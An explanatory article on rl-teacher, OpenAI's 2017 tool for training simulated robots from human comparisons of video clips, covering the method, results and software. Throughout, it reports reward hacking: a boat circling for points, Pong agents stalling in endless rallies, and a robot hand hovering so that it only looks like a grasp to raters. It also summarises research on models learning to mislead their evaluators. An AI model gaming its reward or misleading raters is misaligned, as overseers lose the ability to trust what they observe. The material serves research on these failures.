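# rl-teacher: OpenAI's 2017 open-source tool for training agents from human comparisons

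## What rl-teacher is and the problem it addressed

rl-teacher is a small open-source program, written in Python, with which a person can train a simulated robot without first defining the task in code. The person watches pairs of video clips of the robot, each clip a second or two long, and picks from each pair the one that looks closer to the behaviour they want. OpenAI, then a research laboratory and now best known for ChatGPT, released the program on 3 August 2017 with a short blog post, OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* (2017). The method was two months old. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, a group drawn from OpenAI and from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had set it out that June in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

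The README that comes with the *rl-teacher* code includes clips of simulated robots trained with the tool. One shows Walker, a robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo that normally learns to move forwards, but which a person taught to dance ballet instead. Others show a one-legged robot doing backflips and a running robot tap-dancing. According to the README, all the videos are cherry-picked.

Tom Brown, one of the paper's six authors and later a cofounder of Anthropic, hosted the code on his GitHub account, where SourcePulse's *Tom Brown*, an entry in a directory of open-source AI projects, lists it. The README credits Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei with the design and with encouraging an open version. Max Harms wrote substantial portions of the system and trained the dancing Walker. Catherine Olsson improved the documentation and made the tool easier to use, and Kevin Frans contributed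 a fast implementation of TRPO, the algorithm that trains most of the robots. Harms, Olsson and Frans did not coauthor the paper.

### Reinforcement learning and the reward function

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and then receives a number called the reward. The agent uses a policy, in this work a neural network, to choose actions from observations, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A programmer ordinarily writes the reward function, the rule that calculates the reward. This function is the only description of the task that the agent gets.

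One example is Hopper, the robot that does the backflips. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation describes a flat, one-legged simulated figure with a torso, thigh, lower leg and foot, joined by three hinges. The agent observes eleven numbers (the torso's height, four angles and six speeds) and chooses three, the torques on the hinges. The standard reward adds a fixed amount for each step in which the robot has not fallen and an amount proportional to its forward speed, then subtracts a small amount for large torques. An agent that maximizes this reward will hop forwards.

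A reward formula causes trouble when it doesn't match what its designers intended. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, with the game's score as its reward. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

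DeepMind (2020) later explained the CoastRunners case as one of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. These rewards can change which policy is best. They don't if they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent gains reward by getting closer to the goal and loses the same amount by going back, so a closed loop adds nothing. The targets in CoastRunners gave points on every lap. A better learning algorithm would not have helped, because circling was worth more points than finishing.

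### The backflip that OpenAI wrote by hand

A backflip has no obvious score to borrow, so someone has to invent one. For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that introduced the method in June, the researchers tried this themselves. They spent two hours on a reward function for Hopper and printed the result in a footnote. For each step of the simulation it comes to:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

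With the documentation for Hopper beside it, the formula can be read term by term:

- backroll is the speed at which the torso rotates, with the sign set so that backward rotation counts as positive.
- height is the height of the torso, about 1.25 metres when the robot starts out standing.
- vel_act multiplies the torque on each hinge by the speed at which that hinge is already turning, and adds up the three products. In physics this is mechanical power. It is positive when the motors drive the joints onwards and negative when they brake them.
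- backslide is the speed at which the robot travels backwards.

The formula multiplies everything else by rotation, so a robot that does not rotate gets no reward, however high it jumps. The other three terms only scale the reward. A robot at standing height that turns backwards at one radian per second, with no power in the joints and no drift, gets a reward of 1.375 for that step. The same rotation at a height of two metres gets 1.6. The formula therefore rewards spinning backwards, and rewards it somewhat more when the robot does it high up and with effort.

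The formula omits much of what a person means by a backflip, including completing the turn and landing on the foot. It also gives a forward roll a positive reward if the joints brake hard enough to make the bracket negative, which at standing height takes a vel_act below about −14. This flaw is easy to overlook, even in a one-line formula. OpenAI reported no agent that exploited it, and the hand-written reward did produce a backflip.

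The researchers then had a person choose between clips. After about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour, Hopper could flip. Meanwhile, the agent had accumulated about 70 hours of experience, simulated much faster than real time. OpenAI called the robot trained on the hand-written formula "a lot less elegant".

This example covers one behaviour and one formula, and the people who judged elegance had developed the method and given the feedback themselves. A written reward could also produce a backflip, although Christiano and colleagues said it was unclear how to engineer a reward for their new behaviours. The example does support the claim that giving feedback took less time and technical skill. Writing the formula took twice as long and required knowing which of eleven numbers was the rotation of the torso, while choosing between clips required knowing what a backflip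 looks like.

### Why demonstrations were not enough

When a task is hard to write down, a person can demonstrate it instead. Imitation learning trains an agent to copy the demonstrations, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain them. Either might have worked for the boat race. Clark and Amodei pointed out that nearly all human players try to finish the course, so an agent that copied them would have tried to finish it too.

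rl-teacher is for training behaviours that a person can recognise but cannot demonstrate. For example, anyone can tell whether the simulated robot Hopper has done a backflip, but nobody can show it how. Hopper's body is so unlike a person's that film of a gymnast does not translate into torques on its three hinges. A person would have to operate the robot directly, choosing three torques 125 times a second at the simulator's default settings. Christiano and colleagues were referring to such robots when they wrote that demonstrations do not suit those with many moving parts and a very non-human shape.

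A person also cannot reward the agent at every step while it practises, because 70 hours of experience at 125 steps a second is more than 31 million steps. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a second neural network, the reward predictor, on the person's comparisons and used it to supply the reward at every step. In their robot experiments each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, so 900 pairs add up to 45 minutes of footage, or about one percent of the agent's experience.

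### The safety motive

Beyond teaching backflips, the researchers who built this were worried about AI safety. A year earlier, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had tried to turn concerns about dangerous AI into problems that people could study experimentally. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, and sorted the causes by where the design goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, may recognise good behaviour but find it impractical to check often, or may have the right objective but a faulty learning process.

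Amodei and colleagues use the running example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by closing its eyes. This is reward hacking, and the boat was a real case of it. They argued that such failures have general causes and are not just careless programming mistakes. One cause is Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. For example, a robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses may pour bleach down the drain.

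Objectives that take a long time to evaluate led more directly to rl-teacher. The office's owner might really want a result that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection, and nobody can inspect every training run for hours. Amodei and colleagues proposed that researchers study agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of steps but have to do well on all of them. One possible solution they listed was a model that learns to predict the reward and fills in the rest, perhaps with the agent asking for feedback where it would be most useful. They thought the basic version "eminently feasible". Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both papers, and the 2017 method is recognisably this proposal, except that the person compares clips instead of supplying a number.

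The same authors saw that a learned reward can also be hacked. If the model assigns absurdly high values to a situation absent from its training data, an agent seeking reward may find that situation. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a study of ways to limit reward hacking, still treats the problem as structural and cites work that calls learned reward models inherently imperfect proxies. Replacing the formula with a person's judgements removes one source of error but adds another, because the network's predictions of those judgements can be wrong.

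OpenAI and DeepMind both presented the work as safety research. In DeepMind's post of 12 June, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) called it the first result of a collaboration with OpenAI on technical AI safety, and warned that getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour. In its own post a day later, OpenAI described removing the need for people to write goal functions as one step towards safe AI. When OpenAI released the code in August, it repeated the safety motive and added a practical one, that the technique also suits any reinforcement learning problem whose reward is hard to specify. The README does not mention safety, and recommends the tool partly because training robots this way is "a lot of fun".

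### Learning from preferences before 2017

The idea of asking people to compare behaviours was at least five years old by 2017. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarms of robots, where an expert can neither write a reward for the individual robot nor demonstrate what it should do, but can say which of two performances was better. In each round, the agent performs a new policy and the expert ranks it against the best one so far. The algorithm describes a performance by the share of time the robot spends in each of its sensory and motor states, fits a weight to each state, and uses the weights to choose which policy to show next. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small test problems, one a simulated cancer treatment.

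Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, published the same year, came closer to what a user of rl-teacher sees. The researchers replaced whole performances with pairs of short snippets, reasoning that people find these easier to judge, and had already argued that an expert may recognise a behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. Their learner also chose its questions actively, for instance by looking for situations in which two plausible policies would behave differently. On the four benchmark tasks, an automated expert that knew a policy the researchers had designed by hand made the comparisons, rather than a person.

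Two years later, in *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) ordered the alternatives by how much they require of the expert. Assigning a reward to every state requires the most, followed by demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and finally ranking two attempts. They also allowed for user mistakes, and found in simulation that when the program's estimate of the user's competence was too low, it chose less informative questions, which led to more mistakes. They taught a small humanoid robot, Nao, to reach a target pose, such as a raised hand. This took about 10 rounds when the task had 13 states, and 24 rounds when it had 20.

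In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, which uses a different kind of feedback. A person evaluates the agent as it acts, and the system learns a reward function from those evaluations. It spreads each evaluation over the agent's last few actions because people take time to react.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that others had already considered the basic approach, that their algorithm followed Akrour's, and that their way of putting questions to people closely followed Wilson's. They claimed scale as their contribution. Akrour's tasks had at most four degrees of freedom or a small number of states, and the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. The 2017 experiments used robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games with no hand-coded features, which required neural networks and a different training procedure. The experiments also needed about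 a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's, but less than ten times as much human time, because people compared short clips instead of whole performances.

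## How comparisons of clips become a reward, and how well it worked

The 2017 method trains the policy and the reward predictor side by side. Christiano and colleagues divided the work into three processes:

1. The policy acts in the simulator or game, and a standard RL algorithm trains it on the predictor's rewards.
2. The system cuts short clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them in pairs to a person, who chooses the better one.
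3. The system refits the predictor to the comparisons collected so far and passes the new version back to the first process.

The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps practising while the person is still deciding, and the reward changes during training. The researchers used TRPO for the robots and A2C for Atari games because these RL algorithms tolerate a changing reward. They also adjusted a bonus for random behaviour so that the robots kept exploring.

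The person can also answer "tie" or "can't tell". The system throws away the "can't tell" pairs and stores every other answer as two weights, μ₁ and μ₂. These are 1 and 0 if the person prefers the first clip, 0 and 1 if they prefer the second, and ½ each for a tie.

### The preference formula

The method needs a rule that connects the predictor's numbers to the person's choices. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of the first clip, and R₂ the same sum for the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is:

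P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Here, the probability depends only on the difference between the totals R₁ and R₂, and equal totals give 50 percent.

Training then adjusts the predictor to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is:

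loss = −(μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P))

The loss is small when the predictor gave a high probability to the choice that the person actually made.

For example, suppose the predicted totals are 1.2 and 0.2. Then P is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or 73.1 percent. People sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious, so the 2017 method assumes that 10 percent of answers are random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives the adjusted probability as 0.9P + 0.05, which is 70.8 percent here. If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.708, or 0.35. If they choose the second, it is −ln 0.292, or 1.23, and training pushes the two totals closer together.

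The adjustment also limits the effect of a mistaken label. The adjusted probability can't fall below 5 percent, so no single label can add more than −ln 0.05, about 3.0, to the loss. Without the adjustment, a wrong label on a pair whose totals differ by 10 would add about 10, and training the predictor to fit it would distort its other estimates. The assumption that 10 percent of answers are random looks reasonable in hindsight. A random answer is right half the time, so the assumption implies 5 percent errors on even the easiest pairs, and Ibarz and colleagues later found mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their human labels.

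The predictor has to give the same reward to the same observation and action wherever they occur. So although a single comparison doesn't identify which moment made a clip better, over hundreds of comparisons the steps that recur in preferred clips end up with higher rewards.

The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe this as the most common assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as this family of methods was later called, and note that other researchers have challenged it. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Any two-step clip then totals −2, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either of two such clips, even if the robot walks towards the goal in one and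 away from it in the other. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a pair of clips that each total −2 to motivate an alternative based on regret, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret fitted human comparisons better than summed reward did.

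Researchers can also get people to make choices that fit the formula better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained raters to follow a particular model of preference and found that their choices then matched it closely, although in a follow-up the training did not carry over to a new task for one of the models. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. The contractors in the 2017 experiments were told to judge only events they saw in the clip and, for Atari, to ignore how the agent got into its situation, so the formula's assumption may have suited them better than it would suit people with no instructions.

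### Stabilising the reward and choosing the pairs

Because a few hundred comparisons are not much data for a neural network, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three predictors, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. They held back about 37 percent of the data to check whether a predictor was memorising answers, and if it was, they penalised large network weights more heavily.

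The system also used the ensemble to choose which clips to show the person. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each predictor estimate which clip would win, and kept the pairs on which the estimates varied most. A pair with estimates of 90, 50 and 10 percent would rank near the top, while a pair with three estimates of 50 percent would rank at the bottom because the estimates are identical, even though none favours either clip. The researchers called this a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how valuable each answer would be.

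Normalisation is necessary because comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step raises both totals equally, so the predicted choice stays the same. The method therefore shifts the rewards to an average of zero and rescales them to a fixed spread. Normalisation is easy to get wrong. Matthew Rahtz, who reimplemented the method as a side project, recounts in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) that faulty normalisation made training fail for a couple of months, while the predictor's accuracy looked fine throughout.

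The system asked for comparisons less often as training went on. In the robot experiments, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy moving at random. After T further steps, the system asked at a rate proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), so the rate halved after two million steps and fell to a quarter of its starting value after six million. The early labels gave the agent a usable reward to start from, and the later ones covered situations that only a more skilled agent reaches.

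Christiano and colleagues also had to remove cues in the environment that revealed the task. An episode of Hopper normally ends when the robot falls over. If the predicted rewards are positive, a robot that stays up collects more of them, so it can learn to balance without any person having preferred balancing. The researchers replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent, and blacked out the score on the screen.

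### Results on robots and Atari games

To measure success, the researchers mostly used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agent. They compared agents trained on human labels with agents trained on synthetic labels, which a program generated from the hidden reward, and with agents trained by ordinary RL on the reward itself.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight robot tasks in MuJoCo, ranging from balancing a pendulum to walking on four legs. With 700 labels, it nearly matched ordinary RL on all of them, though training was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than agents given the true reward. The researchers first suggested that the learned reward gave better guidance along the way. In the conference version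 of the paper, they added that changes in the scale of the rewards or the bonus for randomness might also explain the result.

On Ant, the four-legged robot, human labels worked clearly better than synthetic ones. Contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which was a useful intermediate goal. The standard reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

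The seven Atari games were harder, and used 5,500 human labels each. Each label compared two 25-step clips, so the labels covered 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of a 50-million-step run. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong, but they never did so with synthetic labels on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human labels usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic labels.

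The best human result was on Enduro, a racing game in which the player must overtake other cars. An agent acting at random almost never overtakes, so ordinary RL had nothing to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed the one trained on the game's score. Leike and colleagues described its play as superhuman.

Later work suggests that the advantage of human labels is less general. Ibarz and colleagues list a score of 0 on Enduro for the 2017 agent with synthetic labels, but their own agent, which used a different RL algorithm (DQN), scored 1,600 with 6,800 synthetic labels. The 2017 agent's trouble on Enduro therefore came at least partly from its RL algorithm. When they compared human and synthetic labels in agents that also learned from demonstrations, human labels did better on only one of nine games and clearly worse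 on three. In Pong and Breakout, the raters had cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes favored dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

The clearest failure was Qbert, where a character hops on tiles to change their colour. With human labels the agent never got past the first level, though with synthetic labels it eventually performed near the level of ordinary RL. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert were confusing to judge. The follow-up partly supports this. Over short stretches of play, the reward learned from people didn't reflect differences such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, although over longer stretches it tracked the score well. Leike and colleagues wrote, more bluntly, that in games like Qbert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all".

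All the human results come from single runs, whereas the other curves average five runs for robots and three for Atari. An author gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks, and one contractor departed from the labelling schedule on Hopper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments from 2018 that trained leading algorithms, including TRPO, on MuJoCo tasks and got learning curves that did not overlap when only the random seed changed. Rahtz had similar trouble with a much simpler task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, where settings that had worked once succeeded in only one of three repeats. The 2017 runs show that human comparisons can train these agents, but small differences between human and synthetic labels on a single task are weak evidence that either works better.

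The researchers also trained behaviours that had no existing reward by giving feedback themselves. Besides the backflip, they used 800 comparisons to teach Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, to move forwards on one leg. They used about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to drive alongside other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor and about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. They concluded that needing fewer labels would soon bring little benefit, since computing already cost nearly as much as labelling. The conference version omits the estimate. Leike and colleagues, however, wrote in their post that the number of comparisons, several hundred to several thousand, would have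 to fall before the method could suit real-world problems.

### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers then removed or changed one part at a time and retrained the agents on synthetic labels. Collecting all the labels at the start of training caused the most striking failure. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

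Early clips show only what an unskilled agent does. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no person has judged. Leike and colleagues blamed the endless rallies on predictors that overestimate the reward in those situations, a weakness of learned rewards that Amodei and colleagues had foreseen in 2016. If labelling continues, the person sees clips of these rallies and can rate them lower.

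Ibarz and colleagues tested this further by training a new agent on the finished, frozen predictor from a successful run. Compared with learning from a predictor that was still changing, performance did not improve significantly on any game, and it was much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen predictors, which is good evidence for continued labelling, at least in Atari games.

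The evidence for choosing pairs by disagreement was much weaker. On some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues dropped it because it brought no improvement and slowed updates to the predictor. *LEMUR* (2026), a study of agents that learn from several people's preferences, tested a related method that picks the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. The gain was modest, and the amount of behaviour shown in each question mattered significantly more. *AERO* (2026) still uses disagreement within an ensemble to decide where to use a limited number of comparisons.

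In the 2017 experiments, single frames worked far less well than clips on the robot tasks. Longer clips were more informative per comparison but less so per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a very short clip. The researchers chose clips of one to two seconds as a compromise.

They also tried training the predictor on the true total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. These exact scores worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the predictor struggled to fit them. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach consistently won. The researchers used comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than scores, but that can't explain the advantage on the robot tasks, since this test involved no people.

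### The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's post describes a failure that the paper doesn't mention. OpenAI was training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and a person judged it from video. The hand learned to hover in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, which looked like a grasp on video although the hand was not holding anything. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

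Continued labelling can correct the Pong rallies because the person can see that nobody is scoring, but it can't correct the hand if hovering and grasping look the same on video. Suppose a rater sees the hand in front of the object, thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the hand is holding it, and values a real grasp at 1 and hovering at 0. Hovering and grasping then both get a reward of 0.8, so an agent that finds hovering easier has no reason to learn to grasp.

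Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assumed that raters see only part of what happens and judge a clip by its expected reward, given what they believe about the rest. Even with unlimited comparisons, standard training favours the policy that looks best to the rater. They proved that if this policy is worse than the one that is actually best, it must lead the rater to overestimate its reward by more than the best policy's, or give up some real reward to make a better impression, or both.

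The white lines worked because they made hovering and grasping look different, but someone first had to notice the trick and work out what information the video lacked. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) classed this kind of limited view as a tractable problem. It classed as fundamental the problem that people can be misled even when the information is available, because the predictor learns what people approve of, which may differ from what is good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) later found this effect in text. After a language model was trained on human approval, raters with only a few minutes per answer were more likely to accept its wrong answers.

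## What the software contains and how a training run proceeds

With rl-teacher, a user runs the 2017 method from a command line and a web browser. OpenAI put the system at under 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents, and divided it into three parts:

- The reward predictor learns from comparisons and supplies the agent's reward. It does not depend on a particular RL algorithm, so users can attach it to agents of their own.
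- The example agents are ready-made RL algorithms that train on the predictor's output.
- The web app shows a person pairs of clips and collects the answers.

According to the announcement, there are three ready-made algorithms, including a version of PPO from OpenAI's collection of reference code. PPO, like TRPO, limits how far the policy can change in one update, but is simpler to compute. The README's installation commands cover only two agent packages, one for TRPO and one for PPO.

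When a person gives the feedback, the training program and the web app run separately. The training program contains the agent and the predictor. It records the robot's behaviour, turns some of it into video and uploads the clips to Google Cloud Storage. The person compares the clips in the web app, and the training program then fits the predictor to those comparisons.

### Testing the parts before involving a person

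The *rl-teacher* README gives new users three runs to try, each using more of the system than the last. The script `teach.py` starts all three, and its `-p` option sets the source of the reward.

With `-p rl`, the agent learns a version of Hopper from the environment's built-in reward function, without a predictor or feedback. The user compares the resulting learning curve with the one in the README. If the robot fails to learn, the problem must be in the MuJoCo installation or the RL agent.

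With `-p synth -l 1400`, the program trains a predictor on 1,400 synthetic labels, and the agent learns from the predictor. This run tests the predictor without the web app or cloud storage. If Hopper learns from its built-in reward but not from synthetic labels, the predictor is the most likely cause. Christiano and colleagues also used 1,400 synthetic labels in their largest synthetic set for robots.

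`-p human` is the only setting that requires a person to watch anything. Matthew Rahtz followed a similar order when he reproduced OpenAI and DeepMind's method. He trained an agent with synthetic preferences on the moving-dot task and then on Pong, and used human preferences for Enduro.

The synthetic run also spaces out its labels differently from the paper. According to the README, the labelling rate decays exponentially, so the number of labels approaches the total the user asked for. If 700 of 1,400 labels have arrived after a certain amount of training, the same amount of training again brings 350 more, then 175, and the total never passes 1,400. Under the paper's schedule, labels also arrive more and more slowly, but they keep coming for as long as the run lasts. If the first 350 take two million steps, the next 350 take four million and the next 350 take eight million. Late in a very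 long run on the exponential schedule, so few new labels would arrive that the predictor would hardly change, which would make it easier for an agent to exploit.

### A run with human feedback

The README's example of a human run uses Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that normally earns reward for bringing its tip close to a target. The suggested goal is to teach the arm to spin counter-clockwise instead. The command, which OpenAI also printed in its announcement, runs `teach.py` with `-p human`, sets the environment to `Reacher-v1` and uses `--pretrain_labels 175` to collect 175 comparisons before the arm starts to learn.

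The run then proceeds as follows:

1. The arm moves at random while the program records 875 clips. The agent does not learn anything yet.
2. The program renders the pairs it wants judged and uploads them, with a left and a right video for each pair.
3. Training pauses. The program prints "0/175 comparisons labeled" and waits.
4. The user opens the web app, clicks on the active experiment and chooses the better clip in each pair. If a clip has not finished loading, the user can wait and refresh the page, or click "Can't tell" to move on.
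5. After 175 comparisons, the program trains the predictor on them until it stops improving.
6. The agent starts to learn from the predicted reward, and the program asks for another comparison every few seconds.

The README does not explain the figure of 175, but it probably comes from the paper. Christiano and colleagues trained their robots with 700 human labels, a quarter of which (175) were for clips from an untrained policy. The contractors in the 2017 experiments averaged three to five seconds per pair. At that pace, a user would spend 9 to 15 minutes on the opening batch and 35 to 58 minutes on all 700.

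The program records five clips for every comparison it is set to request, although each comparison uses only two. For 175 comparisons, it records 875 clips, and the user sees at most 350 of them.

During the run, the program also prints the average "true" reward per episode, which is about −10.5 for the untrained arm in the README's example. This score comes from Reacher's built-in reward function, and the agent does not train on it. It measures how well the arm reaches for the target, so someone teaching the arm to spin has to judge progress from the clips instead.

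The example command sets no limit on the number of labels, so the program requests them at a steady rate. If an answer takes three to five seconds and a new question arrives every few seconds, the user has little time for anything else. The contractors' workload was meant to shrink during training, but in practice they worked at uneven rates.

### How closely the code follows the paper

According to the README, the three parts and their connections to OpenAI Gym, a library of standard RL environments, "implement the full system" in the paper. The Reddit post announcing the release described it as a simplified version. "Full" is too strong in one respect, because rl-teacher did not support the Atari games that made up half of the paper's experiments. Those games required a separate extension.

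The README and the announcement do not specify whether rl-teacher includes several other features. The table compares the features they document with those in the paper and in Rahtz's reproduction, which lists what it omits.

| Feature | Christiano and colleagues | *rl-teacher* | Rahtz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | MuJoCo robots and Atari | MuJoCo robots | Moving dot, Pong, Enduro |
| RL algorithm | TRPO for robots, A2C for Atari | TRPO or PPO | A2C |
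| Number of predictors | Three, averaged | Not documented | One |
| Choice of pairs | Greatest disagreement among predictors | Not documented | Random |
| Protection against memorising answers | Adjustable penalty on large weights, with dropout in some domains | Not documented | Dropout |
| Share of answers assumed random | 10 percent | Not documented | None |
| Labelling rate | Falls during training | Falls for synthetic labels, steady for human labels with no limit set | Steady |

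Dropout in the table means switching off random parts of a neural network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any one part.

There is weak evidence that rl-teacher chooses its pairs of clips at random. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) describes an interface that draws two clips at random and attributes it to the 2017 paper, which in fact chose pairs by disagreement. The researchers may have taken the random draw from rl-teacher's code. The description of a related repository, *RLHPS*, opens with almost the same words as the rl-teacher README, and its GitHub account, kaichiuwong, matches the name of the second author, KaiChiu Wong. But the researchers could also have simplified the design themselves.

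rl-teacher could have left out all four undocumented features and still worked. Rahtz's agent learned to drive alongside other cars in Enduro with a single predictor, random pairs, no penalty on large weights and no allowance for random answers. In his early experiments, random pairs even seemed to give training a better chance of success.

He left out the allowance for random answers because he could not see how to add it in a way that would affect training. However, the allowance has a large effect when a label is badly wrong. Suppose the predicted totals of two clips differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower total. With the allowance in the formula, that label pushes the totals together less than a thousandth as strongly as it would without it. A user who sometimes presses the wrong key would therefore benefit from knowing whether rl-teacher includes the allowance.

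According to the documentation, rl-teacher fits the predictor fully before the robot starts to learn in the human run. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, described a separate round of predictor training before RL only for Atari, so that the agent wouldn't learn a bad policy from an untrained predictor and be unable to recover.

### The trained tricks

The README shows Walker dancing ballet, Hopper doing a backflip, Cheetah tap-dancing, and Reacher doing the "opposite" of its usual task, which presumably means keeping away from the target. Each robot appears beside one trained by ordinary RL. Cheetah learned with PPO and the other three with TRPO. Only the backflip also appears in the paper.

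Ballet and tap-dancing show the tool's value better than Reacher does. In Reacher, a programmer could probably get the opposite behaviour by changing the sign of the reward term that penalises distance from the target. Ballet has no similar term to reverse, and no score to measure whether the robot had learned it.

The README gives neither the number of comparisons behind each trick nor the number of failed attempts. The videos are cherry-picked, so they show that the behaviours are possible but not how often a new user would get them. Comparing these agents with their counterparts also does not test human feedback against hand-written rewards, because the counterparts learned the standard tasks and had no hand-written reward for ballet.

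### What made the tool hard to run

Before labelling the first clip, a user in 2017 had to install Python 3.5, TensorFlow (Google's library for neural networks) and, separately, the MuJoCo simulator, which required a licence. The user also had to run two small servers for the web app and set up a Google Cloud account with a storage folder for the clips. The README's commands made this folder readable by anyone on the internet, which matters little for videos of a robot arm but would make it unsuitable for private material.

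Most of the remaining setup problems came from video. The training machine had to draw the robot on a screen to produce clips for people to judge. On a laptop, the drawing window kept jumping in front of whatever the user was doing, including the labelling page. The README calls this "annoying" and recommends training on a remote server with many processors while labelling on one's own computer. Many servers have no screen, and on those the user had to install XDummy, a program that imitates one, along with ten other packages. The developers had tested these instructions on Ubuntu 14.04, a version of Linux from 2014.

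Rahtz's reproduction plays each pair of clips in a window on the user's screen, and the user types L, R or E (for equal) in the terminal. It is much easier to set up because it doesn't need rl-teacher's web app or a cloud account. The web app suits feedback from people who are not at the training machine, such as the contractors in the 2017 experiments.

MuJoCo has been free since DeepMind bought it in 2021, but other obstacles have grown. Python's developers stopped supporting version 3.5 in 2020. TensorFlow has moved to version 2, which does not run most older code unchanged, and Rahtz notes that version 1 needs Python 3.7 or below. Anyone who wants to use rl-teacher now must therefore either recreate a software environment from 2017 or rewrite parts of the code for current libraries.

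Nobody appears to be doing that work in the original repository. SourcePulse's 2026 entry for *rl-teacher* lists the project as inactive and dates the last change to about three years earlier. There had been no new issues or proposed changes in the previous 30 days. The project had 562 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks, and had gained one in the past month. SourcePulse also warns that the README has no licence information, which could be a problem for companies that want to reuse the code, although developers often put the licence in a separate file.

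## What was built from it, and how the method reached language models

The clearest descendant of rl-teacher is rl-teacher-atari, by Max Harms, who had written much of the original. Harms's GitHub profile, Raelifin, lists it as a fork, a separately developed copy, and it added the Atari games that rl-teacher lacked. Neither project still has a maintainer.

According to the *rl-teacher* README, Harms's version also uses a red-black tree to order the clips more efficiently. The tree keeps the clips sorted from worst to best, and the person first compares a new clip with one near the middle. The program then repeats this within the better or worse half, depending on the answer, until only one position is left. The tree rearranges itself as clips arrive so that its longest branch is never more than about twice the length of its shortest, which keeps the number of comparisons low.

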